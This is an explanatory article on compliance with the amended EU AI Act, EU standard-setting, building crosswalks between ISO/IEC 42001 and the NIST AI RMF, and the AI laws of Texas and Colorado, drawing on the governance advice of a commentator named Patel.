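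A provider that has lawfully put a type and model of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep supplying it after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This helps the maker of a stable device more than a software company, which may want to retrain its model every few months.

### Patel's coverage of the amendments

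Patel covered these negotiations in the newsletter. In earlier editions, he explained why the EU was amending its digital laws, examined the Commission's proposal and compared it with the Council's position. Edition 44 added the European Parliament's position to the comparison, which Parliament had adopted on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

Patel's *EU AI Act Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026) condenses more than 180 pages of legislative text into one chart, which compares the positions of the Commission, Council and Parliament with the existing law in eight domains. The accompanying article notes that the Council and Parliament had cut back some of the Commission's bolder simplifications, including those on processing sensitive data and registering systems exempt from the high-risk rules.

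Patel calls it "telling" that substantial amendments came so soon after the Act entered into force in August 2024. He reads them as a sign of how hard it is to regulate AI as early as the EU did, a difficulty he says governments such as the UK's had warned about. He also sees them as a sign of growing pressure within the EU to make life easier for businesses.

The article does not mention harmonised standards, but their history supports his first point. The EU set a deadline for complying with the Act before anyone had agreed on the technical details needed to comply. Another problem was that the Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act was final, so JTC 21 began work while the law was still changing. A longer gap between adopting the Act and applying it might have avoided some of these problems without delaying its adoption.

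Patel also tells companies that the new date for Annex III systems would give them "16 additional months to get compliant". That figure is correct, but a company that waits for the standards will have far less time, because much of the extension will have passed before they appear. The extension was also still only a proposal when edition 44 came out. One reader commented that companies had to choose between preparing for August 2026 and betting on a delay that had not yet become law.

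### Criticisms of European standard-setting

Harmonised standards give private bodies a large influence over what a public law means in practice, and much of the criticism starts from there.

One complaint is that the standards cost money to read. The AI Act is free, but DIN (2026) offered the draft of EN 18286 alone from €149.80. A company that sells high-risk AI can easily afford that, though it will have to buy several standards. The price is a bigger obstacle for a rejected job applicant or a small charity that wants to know what the seller should have tested. Standards bodies reply that sales fund their work, which explains the price but does not answer the objection that people should be able to read the rules that affect them.

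In a case about toy safety standards, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 5 March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. People can therefore ask the Commission for a copy of a standard, but the ruling did not require standards bodies to stop selling standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, has focused on who writes the standards. In questions to the Commission, it objected that the public could not see meeting minutes or a list of participants, and that strict confidentiality rules bound the participants. Without that information, it is hard to judge who influences the standards. Large technology companies can more easily afford to send staff to meetings for years than most charities can.

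The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle for standards organisations. It cited World Trade Organization principles and the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting. This reply is weak because a code of conduct doesn't show outsiders who attended or what they argued for.

There is better evidence that other interests can take part in the process. The consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) also follows the work. Its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that stakeholders in any CEN-CENELEC member country can comment during the enquiry, even if they do not belong to a national standards body. However, commenting on a finished draft probably gives them less influence than belonging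 to the group that wrote it.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent, inclusive and accountable. In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, but the request shows that an independent EU office did not consider the existing arrangements good enough.

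More openness would not settle who should make judgements about rights. Suppose a standard for recruitment tools allowed the shortlisting rate for women to fall to a certain fraction of the rate for equally qualified men. Choosing that fraction would mean deciding how much unequal treatment applicants must accept, even though the figure would look technical. Technical experts can explain how to measure the difference, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how large it may be.

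Defenders can point out that elected lawmakers set the aims, that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and that Article 41 lets the Commission step in if a standard neglects fundamental rights. Discrimination law still applies, whatever a standard permits. These are real safeguards, but the review depends on Commission officials noticing a value judgement in a long technical document.

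A committee could avoid the problem by requiring the provider of the ranking tool to choose and justify its own figure. The provider would then decide how much bias was acceptable in its own product, much as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, and applicants would have even less say than they had in the committee.

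## Using one compliance programme for several regimes

A company that operates in several countries can run a separate compliance programme for each law and standard, or build one set of controls and check it against all of them. Caroline Louveaux, who is in charge of privacy and AI responsibility at the payments company Mastercard, described a single global framework on *The Road to Accountable AI*, a podcast hosted by the business ethics professor Kevin Werbach. Mastercard has aligned its framework with the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and other standards. Patel's advice also points towards a single set of controls, although his slides list the parts of a programme without explaining how to match them to particular laws.

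### Patel's pillars and tailoring factors

The five pillars of AstraZeneca's framework that Patel described in the AI Unscripted interview (policies, risk assessments, a record of AI activities, regulatory tracking and training) all reappear in some form among the ten on the April 2026 slides. The other five in Patel's list are:

- procurement and third-party risk management
- operating model and oversight
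- assurance, audit and KPIs (key performance indicators)
- technical guardrails and tooling
- streamlined digital governance

The slide does not explain these headings. "Streamline digital governance" most likely means joining AI reviews to a company's existing privacy, security and data reviews, so that a project team doesn't answer the same question in each one. The five pillars described AstraZeneca's own programme, whereas the ten are general advice, so the longer list does not show that the programme doubled in size.

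Patel then lists eight factors for tailoring a programme: culture, values, risk tolerance, AI maturity, use of AI, industry focus, jurisdictions and relevant laws. A company has some control over its values and risk tolerance, but it can usually avoid a law only by leaving the market. A company with a high risk tolerance might reasonably give a marketing chatbot only a quick review, but it must still meet its legal duties.

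### Why a programme cannot cover all AI equally

Patel warns against trying to govern all AI because he expects AI to become part of nearly all software. A company therefore has to concentrate on the riskiest uses.

For everyday uses of AI, he proposes "guidance, greenlight and guardrails" instead of reviewing each use individually. Staff learn how ordinary uses can create legal or ethical risks. The company tells them which tools and data sources it has approved, and technical limits in those tools flag problems and track how people use them.

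Reviewers then have more time for decisions that could seriously affect someone's life. In the podcast, Patel gave the example of recruitment, where he said a company using a model it could not explain would probably be in a difficult legal position. He said accuracy might matter more than an explanation in other settings.

The AI Act is proportionate in a similar way, because its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. But a tool's category can change with its use. Suppose a company approves a chatbot for drafting emails, and a manager starts using it to rank CVs. That use is high-risk under the Act, and the company may have taken on the duties of a provider by changing the chatbot's purpose. A company can therefore safely apply light rules to everyday tools only if someone notices when their use changes in this way.

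### What the AI Act requires and what it makes necessary

Patel was a guest on Werbach's podcast in November 2025. According to Werbach's episode notes, he said that the AI Act incorporates core pillars of AI governance, such as literacy, risk classification and an AI inventory, which makes them essential for compliance. The notes paraphrase him, and he may have put it more carefully. His point is sound as practical advice, but the Act treats these three pillars quite differently.

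Article 4 of the AI Act expressly imposes a literacy duty on providers and deployers of AI systems, whatever the level of risk. When Patel spoke, it required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Another law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), also treats the measures as mandatory.

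During the negotiations, Patel noted that Parliament seemed keener than the Commission or the Council to keep a broad and explicit duty. The final text keeps the duty on companies but requires less of them. A company that offers no training or other support is still in breach, but an authority would now find it harder to fault a company whose employees took a reasonable course and learned little from it. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

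The Act sets the risk categories that determine a company's obligations, but no article requires a company to classify every system it has. The clearest exception is that a provider who believes its system is not high-risk, despite having a use listed in Annex III, must document its reasons before releasing the system. In other cases, a company classifies its systems because it cannot otherwise know which duties apply.

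The Act requires providers to enter high-risk systems in an EU database, but it does not require companies to keep a general inventory of the AI they use. Even so, Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) recommends mapping and classifying AI systems as the first step. A firm with two AI tools could do this from memory, but a company the size of AstraZeneca could not, so an inventory is essential in practice for Patel's usual audience.

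### How to make a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. A company can use one to build a shared programme in five steps:

1. List the requirements of each law or framework.
2. Group the requirements that have the same purpose.
3. Write one control for each group that satisfies the strictest requirement in it.
4. Attach evidence that the control works, such as test results or training records.
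5. Record any requirement that the shared controls do not meet.

NIST hosts a crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 that already completes much of the first two steps. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the crosswalk's provider. NIST warns that a listing does not mean that either document fully covers the other.

Some of the matches in the NIST crosswalk are close. The NIST subcategory on monitoring a system in use corresponds to ISO provisions on monitoring and event logs. The match for the AI inventory is much weaker. The corresponding ISO guidance covers documenting the data, tools, computing power and people that a system needs. A company could complete those records for one system without knowing how many others it has.

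The row on fairness has a similar problem. NIST asks organisations to evaluate bias and document the results, and the crosswalk matches this to ISO guidance on assessing the impact on individuals and society. A company could write a thoughtful impact assessment without comparing a tool's results for men and women.

The crosswalk also uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and has some mistakes. For example, it labels entry B.3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. A company should check every row it relies on against the published standard.

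The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 with a separate catalogue of controls. It labels the type of each match and records the clauses that have none, which makes gaps much easier to see than in Microsoft's table, where matches are not graded.

Companies have to do more of the work themselves for the AI Act. The only crosswalk on NIST's list that mentions it dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal.

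### Illustration: a recruitment tool in Germany and Texas

This illustrative example does not come from Patel. A multinational builds a tool that screens job applications and uses it only for its own hiring in Germany and Texas.

The company has a provider's duties even if it keeps the tool in-house, because the AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The company is therefore both provider and deployer. The tool is high-risk, so the Act's postponed duties will apply to it in full.

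The table compares five controls. Its entries for the AI Act, like those in the list of extra duties below, are based on the Act's 2024 text, so the company should check the details against the amended version.

| Control | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Records of the resources a system uses | An inventory of AI systems | No general inventory, but an entry in the EU database |
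| Risk assessment | Assessments of risk and of the impact on people and society | Likelihood and size of each impact | A continuous process that covers health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Human oversight | Guidance on design processes, documentation and information for users | Defined and documented oversight processes | People who can understand, override and stop the tool |
| Logging | Event logs | No separate subcategory | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
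| Monitoring | Monitoring in operation and regular evaluation | Monitoring in use | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |

One inventory entry can serve all three documents if it records the tool's purpose, owner, version, data and where it is used. The company should add the tool's legal classification in each place, because the tool is high-risk in Germany, while Texas law has no such category.

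**Risk assessment.** The company should base this control on the AI Act, which requires it to consider applicants' rights as well as its own business risks. For example, it would compare shortlisting rates by sex, age and ethnicity. Ethnic data is sensitive under EU law, but the new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use it to detect bias if other data would not be enough. They have to restrict access, prevent other parties from seeing the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. If the Texas office is a separate legal entity, it might count as another party, so the company should not simply pool the two countries' data.

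The AI Act is again the strictest on **human oversight**. Recruiters need the training and authority to reject the tool's recommendations. The company should check whether they ever do, because recruiters who accept every ranking aren't overseeing the tool. The same screen and training would work in Texas at little extra cost.

**Logging.** The strictest rule is harder to identify here. The AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months, and US federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for a year, but EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The company would probably do best with one logging system and a different retention period for each place.

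The company can monitor errors, complaints and shortlisting rates in one place. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the company might have to report any discrimination it found in Germany to the authorities. The shared process therefore needs a separate step for Germany.

After this, the company still has duties that only the AI Act creates. It must:

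- carry out a conformity assessment before it starts using the tool
- prepare the technical documentation that the Act prescribes
- sign an EU declaration of conformity and apply the CE marking
- register itself and the tool in the EU database
- inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the tool at work, where the Act requires this, and tell applicants that it uses the tool

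Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor full use of the NIST AI RMF replaces any of these. The AI Act also allows member states to give workers stronger protection, so the company has to check German employment law, including the rights of its works council.

### How Texas and Colorado treat voluntary frameworks

Texas gives companies a legal reason to follow a voluntary framework. Its AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. The law firm Benesch quotes the law's definition of a deployer as someone who deploys a system for use in Texas, so the law covers the multinational.

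The Texas law is much narrower than the AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* explains that the law limits enforcement to a few listed harms. One is unlawful discrimination, but only if the developer or deployer intended it. Federal employment discrimination law still applies, so the company has reason to test for accidental bias in Texas too.

A company that discovers its own violation may have a defence, though law firms describe it differently. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the company must have found the problem through feedback, testing, state guidelines or a risk review, and must also substantially comply with a recognised risk framework. Baker Botts presents compliance with the NIST AI RMF or another recognised standard as a separate safe harbour.

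The statute appears narrower than Baker Botts suggests, and seems to attach the framework condition only to violations found through an internal review. The multinational should not assume that adopting the NIST AI RMF is enough to protect it. It should also run tests and reviews that could uncover a violation, and keep the results. The bias tests it carries out for Germany would help.

ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly count as a recognised framework too. A cautious company would still record how it follows the NIST AI RMF, because a management system standard is not quite the same as a risk management framework.

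Colorado once gave both documents a larger role. Its 2024 AI Act required deployers of high-risk systems to have a risk management programme and named the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for it. The act also offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and corrected violations they had found themselves.

That act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

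ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies still have to disclose their use of automated tools in important decisions and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) reports that the law also requires human review.

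Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News that the original act was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

The repeal removed the risk management duties for which the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 were benchmarks, so following either one probably now brings much less legal benefit in Colorado. If the multinational began hiring there, its logs and trained recruiters would help it meet the new duties on records and human review. An annual impact assessment written for the old act would no longer meet any specific Colorado requirement, though the company might still need one for Germany.

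### The case against a single programme

A shared programme can hide differences between the rules it combines. If a company's spreadsheet has one line for human oversight, a manager may mark it complete because the user manual explains how to supervise the tool. That could match the ISO guidance in Microsoft's crosswalk, but the AI Act requires people who can override the tool. Patel's tailoring factors do not help much, because someone has to read the original provisions. His assurance pillar could help if the people checking the controls test them against the wording of each law as well as the company's summary.

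Writing every control to the strictest rule can also waste money where the law is more lenient. If the multinational built another screening tool for use only in Texas, it would have no legal reason to prepare an EU declaration for it. Patel's factors cover this case well because they include both jurisdictions and relevant laws. The company could use the same bias tests everywhere and prepare EU paperwork only for tools it uses in the EU.

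The company's values limit how far it should take this. A company that says it treats all applicants fairly would struggle to explain why it tests for bias in Germany and not in Texas, even if there were a legal reason for the difference.

The hardest part of running a shared programme is keeping it up to date. In the spring of 2026, Patel said AI governance practitioners were in an "unenviable position" because they had to follow proposed amendments to a "fiendishly complex" law. Colorado replaced its act in the same year, and NIST is revising its framework. If a company has a separate programme for each law, a change to one law affects only one programme. In a shared programme, the company has to check whether the changed law was why a control was so strict, and whether another law still requires it to be.

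Under Patel's regulatory compliance pillar, someone is responsible for noticing such changes, but the company still has to decide how to respond. A company that designed its training to meet the old literacy duty could now legally do less. Patel would probably advise against that, since he called training the most important of his original five pillars before the EU relaxed the rule.
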